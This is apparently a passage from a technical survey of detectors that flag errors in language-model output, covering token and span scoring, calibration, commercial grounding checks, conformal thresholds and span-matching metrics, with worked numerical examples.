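The largest TokenHD detector did about as well on subjects absent from its training as on mathematics, with F1 scores of 65.5 on graduate-level science questions, 65.9 on olympiad physics and 64.4 on financial calculations. GPT-4o-mini wrote these solutions too, so their style was similar to that of the training text.

Errors were harder to locate in code than in mathematics. The next table compares the detector trained only on mathematics with a version also trained on code and mathematical solutions by a second generator, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The first number in each pair is the F1 on flawed solutions, and the second is the percentage of tokens left unflagged in correct ones. For code, the reference labels came from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

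| Test | Generator | Mathematics only | Broader training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeElo | GPT-4o-mini | 49 / 99 | 74 / 95 |
| CodeElo | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 / 95 | 68 / 91 |
| LiveCodeBench-Lite | GPT-4o-mini | 41 / 99 | 70 / 94 |
| LiveCodeBench-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28 / 98 | 57 / 90 |
| Math-500 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41 / 96 | 42 / 97 |

Training on code raised F1 on all four code tests but also caused more false alarms. Training on Gemini's mathematical solutions hardly improved the detection of errors in Gemini's mathematics. Gemini's mistakes may be harder to find, in which case more examples of the same kind won't be enough.

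Min and colleagues also tried a less resource-intensive method, training separate detectors for mathematics and code and combining their weights. This worked fairly well on code but badly on mathematics, where one of the combined detectors flagged 73 percent of the tokens in Gemini's correct solutions.

Process reward models for code also require a definition of a step. *FunPRM* (2026) treats each function as one step and scores it by the estimated chance that the finished program will be correct, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the function contains a mistake.

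Some programming errors are hard to detect by reading the code. When Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge scored complete answers, 87 percent of the mathematical answers it rated above 0.9 were correct, compared with only 74 percent of the programs. The researchers attribute the difference to unusual inputs that make a program fail a hidden test, which a model can't observe without running the code.

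## What do the probabilities for each part of an answer look like?

A token-level detector gives each token an error score, so an answer of a few hundred words gets several hundred scores, most of them close to zero. The sentence below and its scores are made up for illustration. Language models often split a word or a year into several tokens, and here "Dijon", "1835" and "Polytechnique" are two tokens each.

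| Gustave | Eiffel | was | born | in | D | ijon | in | 18 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

| and | studied | at | the | École | Poly | technique | in | Paris | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The sentence gives the wrong birth year and the wrong school. Eiffel was born in 1832, not 1835, and studied at the École Centrale. In the year, only "35" has a high score, because the "18" is correct. The wrong school has middling scores on three tokens. Eiffel was born in Dijon, so the 0.55 on "ijon" is a false alarm. The other fifteen tokens all score below 0.15.

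### Why most scores are near zero

Detectors give most words a low probability of error because most words in most answers are not wrong, and words such as "was" and "in" can hardly be wrong by themselves. Detectors also learn in training to reserve high scores for the kinds of detail that their labels cover. Obeso and colleagues sorted the labelled spans in one model's answers by type and found that dates, people and organisations were the most common.

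Their published examples look much like the constructed sentence. In a long legal answer, yellow highlights show the probe's scores, with stronger colour for higher ones. Most of the text has no highlight, partly because the figure hides every score below 0.4, so a word with a score of 0.39 would look as safe as one with a score of 0.01. The cut-off is 0.25 in their medical example and 0.30 in their mathematical one. A cut-off of 0.4 would leave highlights in the constructed sentence only on "ijon", "35" and "École Polytechnique".

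Min and colleagues describe the same pattern in mathematics, where their TokenHD detector gives high scores to likely errors and scores near zero to everything else. In a test that indirectly supports this, they moved either the threshold for a flag or the threshold for counting a token as wrong in the reference labels from 0.5 to 0.45 or 0.55. F1 changed by at most 1.7 percentage points on four sets of mathematics and science problems, and by at most 3.4 points on financial calculations. If many tokens had scores near 0.5, the shift would probably have changed more flags and had a larger effect on F1.

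Graded scores also contain more information than a list of marked passages. A language model asked to list the errors in a solution in effect gives each token a score of 1 or 0, so the tokens in an error it overlooks get the same score as correct ones. A detector may give those tokens 0.3, which is too low for a flag but still ranks them above most of the text. On flawed solutions to four sets of mathematics problems, the largest TokenHD detector had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.85 for o4-mini, the best of the critics that had labelled its training data. o4-mini had the higher F1 on all four sets, so the detector was better at ranking tokens but not at marking them at a fixed threshold.

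### The first token of an error

Some tokens within a wrong phrase are easier to detect than others. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) studied the spans that human annotators had marked as wrong in RAGTruth. They recomputed the probabilities that four open-weight models, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, assigned to the tokens of their own answers. They tested how well the model's uncertainty, measured by token entropy and by perplexity, separated wrong tokens from correct ones at each position in a span. For a single token, perplexity is high when the model assigned that token a low probability.

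The AUC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a span with all four models, but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens, which is little better than guessing.

The likely reason is that the first token largely determines the rest. When a generator names the school where Eiffel studied, it may give "Poly" a low probability. Once it has written "Poly", the next token is almost certain to be "technique", even if he didn't study there.

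This has a large effect on measured accuracy, because the marked spans have a median length of six to eight tokens. Suppose every span has seven tokens, with an AUC of 0.80 for the first and 0.52 for each of the others. The AUC over all wrong tokens is the average:

(0.80 + 6 × 0.52) ÷ 7 = 0.56

A measure that is fairly good at finding where errors begin can therefore look almost useless when every token counts equally.

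Snel and Oh also checked whether the first few tokens of any stretch of text look unusual, by comparing the marked spans with tokens from error-free answers and with tokens that came before the first error. The first wrong token still stood out. However, they grouped the comparison tokens by position in the answer, not by position in a phrase, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the first word of a new phrase may be harder to predict than the rest even when the phrase is true. The AUC for first tokens also varied greatly between answers, so the average of 0.8 is a poor guide to any single answer.

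The finding is about the generator's own uncertainty, and a trained detector can behave differently. The entropy at "technique" reflects only the choice of that token, while an encoder that reads the whole answer can connect it with "Eiffel" and "studied" and keep the score high. The scores also depend on how the detector is trained. If every token in a wrong span has the label 1, the detector learns to raise the scores of all of them. Obeso and colleagues' span penalty instead favours a high score on the most informative token, which may come last, as "2002" does in "born in 2002".

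### From token scores to span scores

Readers need flags on whole phrases rather than on fragments like "ijon", so software has to turn token scores into spans. In the constructed sentence, joining neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5 produces "ijon", "35" and "Polytechnique". This leaves out "École", which scores 0.48. Two of the three flags also start in the middle of a word or number unless the software extends them.

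The alternative is to fix the spans first, for example by having another model pick out names and dates, and then to calculate one score for each. Two simple rules are the maximum and the mean:

maximum = the highest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

| Span | Correct? | Token scores | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijon | Yes | 0.13, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 1835 | No | 0.08, 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
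| École Polytechnique | No | 0.48, 0.66, 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the maximum flags all three spans, including Dijon, which is correct. The mean flags only the school and misses the wrong year. Either rule could flag only the two errors with a better threshold, such as 0.6 for the maximum or 0.45 for the mean, so each rule needs its own threshold.

The rules also rank the errors differently, so a reader with time to check only one detail would look up the year when using the maximum and the school when using the mean.

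The mean depends heavily on where the span begins and ends. If the span for the year were "in 1835", its mean would fall from 0.48 to 0.33, just below the mean for Dijon. No threshold on the mean could then flag the year without also flagging Dijon, which is the correct birthplace. The maximum would still be 0.88. This sensitivity is a serious weakness of the mean, since even careful annotators disagree about where an error begins and ends.

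The maximum also has a weakness, because one stray score is enough to cause a false alarm. Suppose each token of a correct span has a 2 percent chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The chance of a false flag is then about 10 percent for a span of 5 tokens and 23 percent for a span of 13. In Obeso and colleagues' data, one span in ten has 13 tokens or more.

The maximum token score suits Obeso and colleagues' probe, because its span penalty requires only one high score in a wrong span. For a detector trained to give every token in a wrong span a high score, the mean may work as well or better, because it smooths out stray scores.

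Combining the token scores as if they were independent chances of error would be a mistake. The three tokens name a single school, so this would count the same possible error three times. The chance that at least one of them is wrong would come to 1 − 0.52 × 0.34 × 0.43 = 0.92, well above any of the three scores.

### From parts to a whole answer

Similar difficulties arise when a system needs one number for a whole answer. Suppose an answer has twenty claims and each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. (Whether a detector's scores can be read as chances in this way is the subject of the next section.) If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

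1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ = 0.64

Each claim's error probability is well below 0.5, so a detector with that threshold would flag none of them, even though the answer as a whole is more likely than not to contain an error.

Errors are rarely independent, though. A generator that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, the school and the career all wrong. Suppose that in one answer out of ten the generator hardly knows the subject and gets 41 percent of its claims wrong, while in the other nine it gets 1 percent wrong. If the detector can't tell the two kinds of answer apart, 5 percent is still the right score for every claim, because 0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.05. But the chance of at least one error is now

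0.1 × (1 − 0.59²⁰) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) = 0.26

The average number of errors per answer is one in both cases. In the second case, they are concentrated in fewer answers.

Without information about how errors cluster, the claim scores only give a range for the chance of at least one error. The range runs from the highest score, 5 percent here, to the sum of the scores, 100 percent. Using the highest score as the probability for the whole answer therefore assumes the most favourable case, in which all the errors occur together.

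Snel and Oh's counts for RAGTruth show that real errors cluster. They label the counts as numbers of spans, but for each of the four models the counts add up to 2,965, the number of answers, so they are almost certainly numbers of answers. Llama-2-13B wrote 1,288 answers with no marked span, 697 with one, 414 with two and 566 with three or more. That makes at least 3,223 spans, or about 1.09 per answer. If these were scattered at random over similar answers, at most 34 percent of the answers would have none, but 43 percent have none. Some of this clustering comes from differences in length and task, which a detector can account for, so the errors that remain uncertain may cluster less.

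Sometimes a system only has to rank answers, not estimate a probability. Min and colleagues tested ranking with TokenHD on mathematics problems that GPT-4o-mini had first answered wrongly. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten new solutions to each problem, and software chose the one with the lowest overall error score.

| Rule for choosing a solution | Chosen solution correct |
|---|---|
| Most common answer, without a detector | 25.8% |
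| Lowest mean over all tokens | 31.8% |
| Lowest mean over the worst 10 percent of tokens | 34.3% |
| Lowest minimum token score | 35.2% |
| Perfect choice | 56.4% |

All three ways of using the scores beat the vote. The mean over all tokens probably did worst of the three because a short error barely raises the mean of a long solution. For example, in a solution of 500 tokens, ten wrong ones might score 0.9 and the rest 0.01. The mean is 0.028, so the flawed solution looks better than a correct one that scores 0.03 on every token. Averaging only the highest-scoring 10 percent of tokens gives 0.19 for the flawed solution and 0.03 for the correct one.

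The success of the minimum is surprising, because it scores a solution only by its safest token, however suspicious the others are. Min and colleagues suggest that a solution's most reliable token is especially informative. The rule may also partly favour length, since longer solutions have more chances to contain a very low score. Its lead over the worst-10-percent rule is tiny. The published percentages fit a sample of 236, which would make the difference two solutions. Min and colleagues didn't report results for the maximum, the rule that Obeso and colleagues use for whole mathematical solutions, so the test doesn't show whether the minimum or the maximum is better.

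### What two commercial services return

Commercial services usually hide the token scores and return something simpler. Google and Microsoft both sell checks that compare an answer with supplied source texts, but their numbers mean different things.

| Service | Output | Applies to | Provider's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Support score, 0 to 1 | Whole answer | Approximate share of claims that the sources support |
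| Google | Optional claim score, 0 to 1 | One sentence | Confidence score |
| Microsoft | True or false | Whole answer | Whether the service found unsupported text |
| Microsoft | "Ungrounded percentage", 0 to 1 | Whole answer | Share of the text that is unsupported |
| Microsoft | List of passages | Spans | The unsupported text, with no score for each passage |

Neither provider's documentation calls any of these numbers a probability.

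According to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the support score "loosely approximates" the share of claims that the sources support. The service treats each sentence as one claim and counts it as unsupported if any part of it lacks support. In one example, the answer is "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet". The first sentence is right, but the second is wrong about Pitt. The support score is 0.54, which means that about half of the answer's sentences have support, not that the answer has a 54 percent chance of being right.

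A support score behaves much like a mean, so an error in a long answer can lower it only slightly. If one sentence in twenty is unsupported, the score should be about 0.95. In another of Google's examples, an answer of two fully supported sentences also scores 0.95. A system that accepts every answer above 0.9 could therefore let through a long answer with an obvious mistake.

The claim scores are more useful for finding that mistake. Google Cloud's *Method*, the technical reference for the same service, lists a start position, an end position and an optional "confidence score" for each claim. A higher score means better support, which is the reverse of an error score. The service also marks sentences that need no check, such as "Here is what I found." Because a claim is a whole sentence, the constructed sentence about Eiffel would get a single score covering both the wrong year and the correct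 birthplace.

Microsoft's service can mark shorter passages but doesn't rank them. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a fast mode, which returns a yes-or-no result, and a slower one that also explains each flagged passage. The response format in Microsoft's *Quickstart* includes an "ungrounded percentage", which is the share of the text that is unsupported, not the detector's certainty. In one example, the source gives a patient's name as Jane and the answer is "The patient name is Kevin." The service flags the whole sentence and returns a percentage of 1. If the same sentence were one of twenty of equal length and the rest were supported, the value would be about 0.05, although the mistake would be just as serious.

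## Does a score of 80 percent mean an 80 percent chance of error?

A score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of error only if the detector is calibrated, and the only way to find out is to compare its scores with labelled text. Most published checks cover whole answers, and there is less evidence on single words and claims.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers check calibration by grouping similar scores into bins and comparing each bin's average score with the share of its parts that are really wrong. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 claims:

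| Bin | Claims | Average score | Share wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Middle | 200 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| High | 100 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A reliability diagram plots these bins, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share wrong on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated detector lie on the diagonal. All three points here lie below it, so the scores are too high. Expected calibration error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

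expected calibration error = 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.091

The calibration error of 0.09 is close to zero, the perfect score, because the 700 easy claims dominate the average. But the claims that score about 0.8 are wrong only half the time. The problem is worse with tokens, because nearly all of them score close to zero. If 980 of 1,000 tokens have a gap of 0.005 and the other 20 have a gap of 0.40, the calibration error is only 0.013, even though those 20 may be the only tokens that the detector flags.

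### Ranking and calibration are separate

As with the steps of mathematical solutions, a detector can be perfectly calibrated and still not help find errors. In the example, this would be true of a detector that gave every claim a score of 0.124, the share of the 1,000 claims that are wrong.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detection methods on 600 whole answers from four small language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The best-calibrated method was semantic entropy, which measures the spread of meanings among several sampled answers. Its calibration error was 0.083, but it separated wrong answers from correct ones barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.527. Self-consistency, which measures how well five sampled answers agree, had a better AUC of 0.638 but a calibration error of 0.372. Most of its scores were between 0.05 and 0.20, but 39 to 69 percent of the answers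 with those scores were wrong.

The result for semantic entropy also depends on reversing the direction of its scores, which Cherif did because the raw scores were higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A user without labelled answers would not know to do this.

Pooling the answers can also hide poor calibration on individual question sets. The models got 2.5 percent of the commonsense questions wrong, 74 percent of the open-domain questions, and 93 percent of the questions in a set designed around common misconceptions, for an average of about 56 percent. A detector that scored every answer 0.56 would look calibrated on the pooled data, but its scores would be much too high for the commonsense questions and much too low for the other two sets.

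### Commercial models that return a probability

Several companies now sell "decision models", which choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing text. The companies describe these numbers as probability estimates or calibrated scores. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests five of these models: jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI, clef from Cloudflare, a Perplexity model abbreviated as pplx, and gpt-6-luna from OpenAI. The paper compares them with gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose language model that was asked to state its own probabilities.

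The test had 9,852 items from six existing datasets, and each item was a whole answer, document or chain of reasoning. Every item came with a question about one of five types of error: contradicting known facts, inventing facts, departing from the source, self-contradiction or disobeying instructions. The model returned a probability that the error was present, and a probability above 0.5 counted as a flag.

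Liu and colleagues mainly measured the calibration of confidence, where confidence is the probability a model assigned to the verdict it chose. A score of 0.2 therefore counts as a "no error" verdict with a confidence of 0.8. On this measure, all the models were overconfident on average. For jev, d1, clef and pplx, confidence exceeded accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points, and the calibration error was between 0.083 and 0.136. The two OpenAI models had larger calibration errors, 0.187 for gpt-6-luna and 0.157 for gpt-6-sol.

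An error score of 0.8 may not mean an 80 percent chance of error, even when the model's confidence is well calibrated. Suppose 100 answers score 0.8 and 60 of them are wrong, while another 100 score 0.2 and none are wrong. The model classifies the first group as wrong and the second as right, with 80 percent confidence in both cases. Its verdicts are correct for 160 of the 200 answers, or 80 percent, which matches its confidence, but an answer that scores 0.8 has only a 60 percent chance of being wrong.

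Another of the study's measures deals with the error score directly. It fits a line between log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p ÷ (1 − p)):

log-odds of a real error = a + b × log-odds of the score

A calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. If b is below 1, the scores are too extreme. The median b was 0.96 for clef, 0.54 to 0.58 for jev, d1 and pplx, 0.44 for gpt-6-luna and 0.36 for gpt-6-sol. If a were 0, a score of 0.8 from clef would mean a 79 percent chance of error. The same score would mean about a 68 percent chance from jev, d1 or pplx, and a 62 percent chance from gpt-6-sol. But a isn't always 0, because some models flag far too much or too little.

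The RAGTruth answers show how large this difference can be. Annotators marked an error in 35 percent of them. The last column is calculated from the two error rates.

| Model | Correct answers flagged | Wrong answers missed | All answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| clef | 3% | 60% | 16% |
| d1 | 7% | 41% | 25% |
| pplx | 3% | 31% | 26% |
| jev | 14% | 21% | 37% |
| gpt-6-sol | 29% | 6% | 52% |
| gpt-6-luna | 70% | 2% | 80% |

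More than half of gpt-6-luna's flags on these answers were false alarms. Its verdicts were right less than half the time at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95. The kind of mistake also changed with the task. When checking whether answers followed their instructions, jev wrongly flagged 56 percent of the answers that did, and gpt-6-luna wrongly flagged 89 percent. When checking chains of reasoning for contradictions, each of the five decision models missed more than half of them.

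Calibration depended more on the text than on the model. The dataset explained 58 percent of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model explained 15 percent. The next table shows averages across the five decision models. The last column gives the AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

| Type of error | Confidence minus accuracy | Calibration error | Right verdict has higher confidence |
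|---|---|---|---|
| Departs from its source | 0.07 | 0.093 | 0.74 |
| Contradicts known facts | 0.07 | 0.103 | 0.70 |
| Invents facts | 0.08 | 0.134 | 0.75 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.13 | 0.136 | 0.70 |
| Disobeys instructions | 0.14 | 0.145 | 0.64 |

Confidence therefore helps only moderately to separate right verdicts from wrong ones, and many wrong verdicts come with high confidence. Confidence was at least 0.9 for 47 percent of gpt-6-luna's wrong verdicts, 69 percent of gpt-6-sol's and 10 percent of clef's. The share for clef was low partly because clef rarely gave confidence that high.

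Even moderate separation can be useful. Liu and colleagues had the most accurate decision model judge every item, then passed its least confident verdicts to a second model, and sometimes a third. This raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points on the two kinds of factual error and on departures from a source, by 0.7 points on instructions, and not at all on self-contradictions. They used the same items to choose how many verdicts to pass on and to measure the gain, but choosing on separate items lowered accuracy by at most about half a point.

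The types of error came from different datasets, so the study can't fully separate the effect of error type from that of the dataset. It also used one prompt for each type, and different wording might have changed the probabilities.

### How training distorts the scores

Some detectors give scores that are too high because their developers gave the rare wrong tokens extra weight in training, as Min and colleagues did for TokenHD. Without the extra weight, a detector can keep its training penalty low by giving nearly every token a low score.

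An idealised calculation shows the effect. Suppose that many similar tokens each have a true probability a of being wrong, and that training puts a weight P on wrong tokens and N on correct ones. The average penalty for giving them all the score s is

penalty = −P × a × log s − N × (1 − a) × log(1 − s)

The penalty is smallest where its slope is zero, which requires Pa ÷ s = N(1 − a) ÷ (1 − s). Solving for s gives

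ideal score = Pa ÷ (Pa + N(1 − a))

With equal weights, the ideal score is a, the true probability of an error. With unequal weights, the odds implied by the ideal score are the true odds multiplied by P ÷ N. Suppose 2 percent of the tokens in the training data are wrong. Under a rule like TokenHD's, P is the share of correct tokens, 0.98, and N is the share of wrong ones, 0.02, so the score overstates the odds of an error by a factor of 49.

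| Ideal detector's score | True chance of error |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2% |
| 0.80 | 7.5% |
| 0.90 | 16% |
| 0.98 | 50% |

A threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag every token that is more likely than average to be wrong, even one with only a 3 percent chance of error. The weighting makes the ideal detector poorly calibrated but doesn't change its AUC, because the tokens stay ranked in the same order.

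The table can't be used to convert TokenHD's scores into probabilities. Min and colleagues' formula calculates the weights separately for each solution, so the distortion depends on the share of its tokens that are wrong. If 10 percent are wrong, the weights multiply the odds by 9 instead of 49. Real detectors also fall short of the ideal. *CORTEX* (2026) describes another detector that weights wrong tokens, this one for answers based on retrieved documents. Its weight is the ratio of correct to wrong tokens in the whole training set, which is again 49 if 2 percent are wrong. The detector then smooths the scores of neighbouring tokens, which changes them further.

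A detector trained without such weights can be well calibrated for parts of an answer. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained one to check answers that a language model picks from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the model should pick the entity "Canberra". The detector scores each chosen entity separately, and the labels come from the benchmark's list of correct answers. On three benchmarks, its calibration error was 0.023, 0.045 and 0.084 without any later adjustment. As in the decision-model study, these figures measure the calibration of the detector's confidence in its verdict.

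The detector could also rank answers by how likely they were to contain errors. On the benchmark with the lowest calibration error, its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.94, compared with 0.72 for guessing. But the conditions were favourable, because the test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, and Sawczyn and colleagues trained a separate detector for each system that produced the answers.

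### Agreement with annotators is not calibration

Entrants in the Mu-SHROOM competition had to submit a probability for every character. The organisers graded these probabilities by their correlation with the share of annotators who had marked each character, called the soft label. According to Huang and colleagues, they used Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of two sets of numbers. It is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the two sets are unrelated.

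Scores in the competition were modest. The system by Vemula and Krishnamurthy, which ranked 18th on average among more than 40 submissions, scored from 0.16 for Chinese to 0.39 for Italian. Bala, Abubakar and colleagues (2025) reported 0.42 for English in *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3*. In the competition's 2026 successor, detectors had to find errors in what models wrote about images. The best systems averaged 0.58 across four languages, as Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*.

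The correlation measures whether a detector's probabilities follow the right pattern within an answer, not whether their values are right, although Vázquez and colleagues write that it rewards "well-calibrated confidence profiles". In the earlier Cape Verde example, a detector that gave every character a tenth of its soft label, such as 0.08 instead of 0.8 for "2000", would score 1. Pearson correlation, which does take the values into account, would also be 1, because changing the scale doesn't affect it. The organisers calculate the correlation for each answer and then average, so a detector's probabilities can be far too high on one answer and far too low on the next without lowering its result.

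The system by Bala and colleagues may be a real example of probabilities that are in a reasonable order but have the wrong values. Its marked spans had an overlap score of 0.032 with the annotators' marks, almost exactly what a system would get by marking nothing. The most likely explanation is that its probabilities rarely passed the threshold for marking a span, although their ordering was among the better ones described here.

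If no annotator marked an error in an answer, there is no order to compare, so the 2026 rules check only whether the detector also found nothing. Read literally, the rules give a score of 0 to a detector that assigns the words of a correct answer sensible probabilities between 0.01 and 0.03, and a score of 1 to one that returns exact zeros.

SpanCalib-VLM, an entry in the 2026 competition, has calibration in its name and correlation as its main evidence for it. Abebe and Moslem (2026), in *SpanCalib-VLM*, combined two models. One gives each token a probability, and its training includes a penalty for the squared difference from the share of annotators who marked the text. The other is a generative model that lists suspicious spans. The final score for each character is

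0.55 × (probability from the first model) + 0.45 × (1 if the second model listed the character, otherwise 0)

On the English validation data, combining the two models raised the correlation from 0.37 for the first model alone to 0.41. A character that the first model gives a probability of 0.10 ends up at 0.505 if the second model listed it and at 0.055 if it didn't. A listing is evidence of an error, but the two weights came from a search on the validation data, and the formula doesn't ensure that characters scored 0.505 are errors about half the time.

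The correlation fell to 0.32 on the official English test. Abebe and Moslem tuned the system on the validation data, so the test figure is the better estimate. They call the measure Pearson correlation, but the organisers define it as Spearman, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

### Rescaling the scores

If a detector ranks answers well but its scores don't match the actual error rates, the simplest fix is to label a set of answers not used in training, sort them into bins by score, and replace each score with the share of answers in its bin that were wrong. In the three-bin example, a score of 0.80 would become 0.50 and a score of 0.50 would become 0.30. This can take few labels. For the judge of mathematical steps described earlier, 100 labeled solutions were enough.

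A conversion that keeps the order of the scores can't improve the ranking, so it won't help a detector whose scores don't separate correct output from errors. It also corrects the probabilities only on average. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example from whole answers by the language model Qwen3-8B. In a group of questions on computer security, the answers with an estimated 70 to 80 percent chance of being correct had an average estimate of 76.1 percent, and 74.7 percent of them were correct, so the estimates looked very accurate on average.

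They then divided these answers by whether the model's written reasoning before answering had included several plausible answers. Only 50.0 percent were correct when it had, compared with 90.6 percent when it hadn't. The estimates were about 76 percent for both groups, too high for the first and too low for the second, and these errors largely cancelled out when the groups were combined. The groups are small (the percentages imply 34 answers in the first and 53 in the second), but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

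The repair is to calibrate within groups as well as overall, which researchers call multicalibration:

1. Assign each labelled answer to groups, such as its topic or whether the reasoning expresses doubt. An answer can belong to several groups.
2. For every combination of group and score, compare the score with the share of answers that are really correct.
3. Find the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by its share of all answers, and replace its score with the observed share.
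4. Repeat until the remaining gaps are small.

Fedorova and colleagues measured the results with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A lower score is better, and an estimate of 0.5 for every answer gives a score of 0.25. Each column covers one of four sets of questions with known answers.

| Scores | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
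|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One conversion for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Calibrated by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Calibrated by topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On three of the four sets, the original scores were worse than assigning 0.5 to every answer. The single conversion produced most of the improvement. Adding the reasoning groups to the topics reduced the Brier score by a further 4.5 to 15 percent. Unlike calibration error, the Brier score also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones, and the groups help with this by adding new information about each answer.

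All of this requires labelled answers that resemble the ones the detector will be used on. When Fedorova and colleagues moved their calibrated predictors between question sets, each performed best on its original set. Labels for rare groups are also hard to collect. Groups based on reasoning can be used only if the generator's reasoning is visible. For token scores, the number of labelled answers matters more than the number of tokens, because tokens in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

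### Thresholds with a guaranteed miss rate

Conformal prediction leaves the scores as they are and chooses a threshold that limits how many errors the detector misses. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) applied this method to whole answers based on retrieved text.

Suppose someone has collected 99 answers known to be wrong and wants to miss at most 5 percent of future errors. They sort the detector's scores for these answers and set the threshold for flagging at the fifth lowest. If a new wrong answer comes from the same kind of source, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions in the order. Only five of those positions are below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is at most 5 percent, no matter how poorly calibrated the scores are.

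The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, and too many of them can make it worthless. Sinha combined three scores based on how similar an answer is to its source, and set the threshold to catch 95 percent of errors. The results depended entirely on the test data.

| Data | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
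| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval, with errors by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The method caught its target share of wrong answers, within sampling error, in all three tests. But in a batch of 100 wrong and 100 correct answers like those in RAGTruth, it would flag about 95 of the wrong answers and 88 of the correct ones. A flagged answer would have a 52 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 50 percent before the check. Lowering the target to allow more misses helped little. With a target of 80 percent on HaluEval, the method still flagged 90 percent of the correct answers.

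These scores were weak, and a better detector would raise fewer false alarms at the same threshold. GPT-4o-mini, given only a prompt, flagged 7 percent of the correct answers on HaluEval, but it caught only 67 percent of the wrong ones.

The limit on the miss rate holds only if new errors resemble the collected ones. A detector whose threshold was set using swapped answers, which are easy to spot, could miss far more than 5 percent of the subtler mistakes that models make on their own. Even when the new errors do resemble the collected ones, the limit applies to the average over all errors, so a detector could miss 1 percent of wrong dates and 20 percent of wrong dosages and still meet a 5 percent target if wrong dosages were rare enough in the collection.

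## How accurate are the flags on unfamiliar kinds of text?

Developers usually test a detector on the kind of text they trained it on. In use, the text may come from a different generator, cover a different subject or have a different format, and the detector's accuracy can fall sharply. Measuring the fall requires a way to score a flag that marks the right error but starts or ends in the wrong place.

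### Scoring a flag with the wrong boundaries

Suppose that annotators mark "1950" in the Eiffel Tower answer and the detector flags "built in 1950". One of the three flagged words is marked, so precision is 1/3. The only marked word is flagged, so recall is 1 and F1 is 0.50. Intersection over union (IoU), the measure used in Mu-SHROOM, is one shared word out of three, or 0.33. For a single answer, either number can be calculated from the other:

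F1 = 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU)

IoU and F1 can rank detectors differently when averaged over several answers. If one detector has an IoU of 0.5 on each of two answers and another has IoUs of 1.0 and 0.05, the second has the higher average IoU (0.53 against 0.50) but the lower average F1 (0.55 against 0.67).

Other measures treat the same flag much more harshly or more kindly. The table scores three flags by words.

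| Annotators mark | Detector flags | F1 | IoU | Exact match | Flag lies inside the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1950" | "built in 1950" | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| "built in 1950" | "1950" | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| "1950" | "Paris" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of answers based on tool output, counts a span as found only if the IoU is at least 0.75. Under that rule, each of the first two flags counts as both a false alarm and a missed error. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) give an example in which the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the unit that annotators marked and the corresponding measure. They propose the rule in the last column, which accepts any flag inside a marked span, but they also show that flagging one character in each marked span earns a perfect score while covering 3.1 percent of the marked text.

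They also measured how well people do on the 154 English test answers in the Mu-SHROOM competition, by treating each annotator's marks as a detector's output and comparing them with the majority of the other annotators. The average IoU was 0.56, and the F1 for exactly matching spans was only 0.29. A detector with an IoU near 0.56 on this text therefore agrees with the annotators about as well as they agree with each other.

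### Seven methods on nine sets of text

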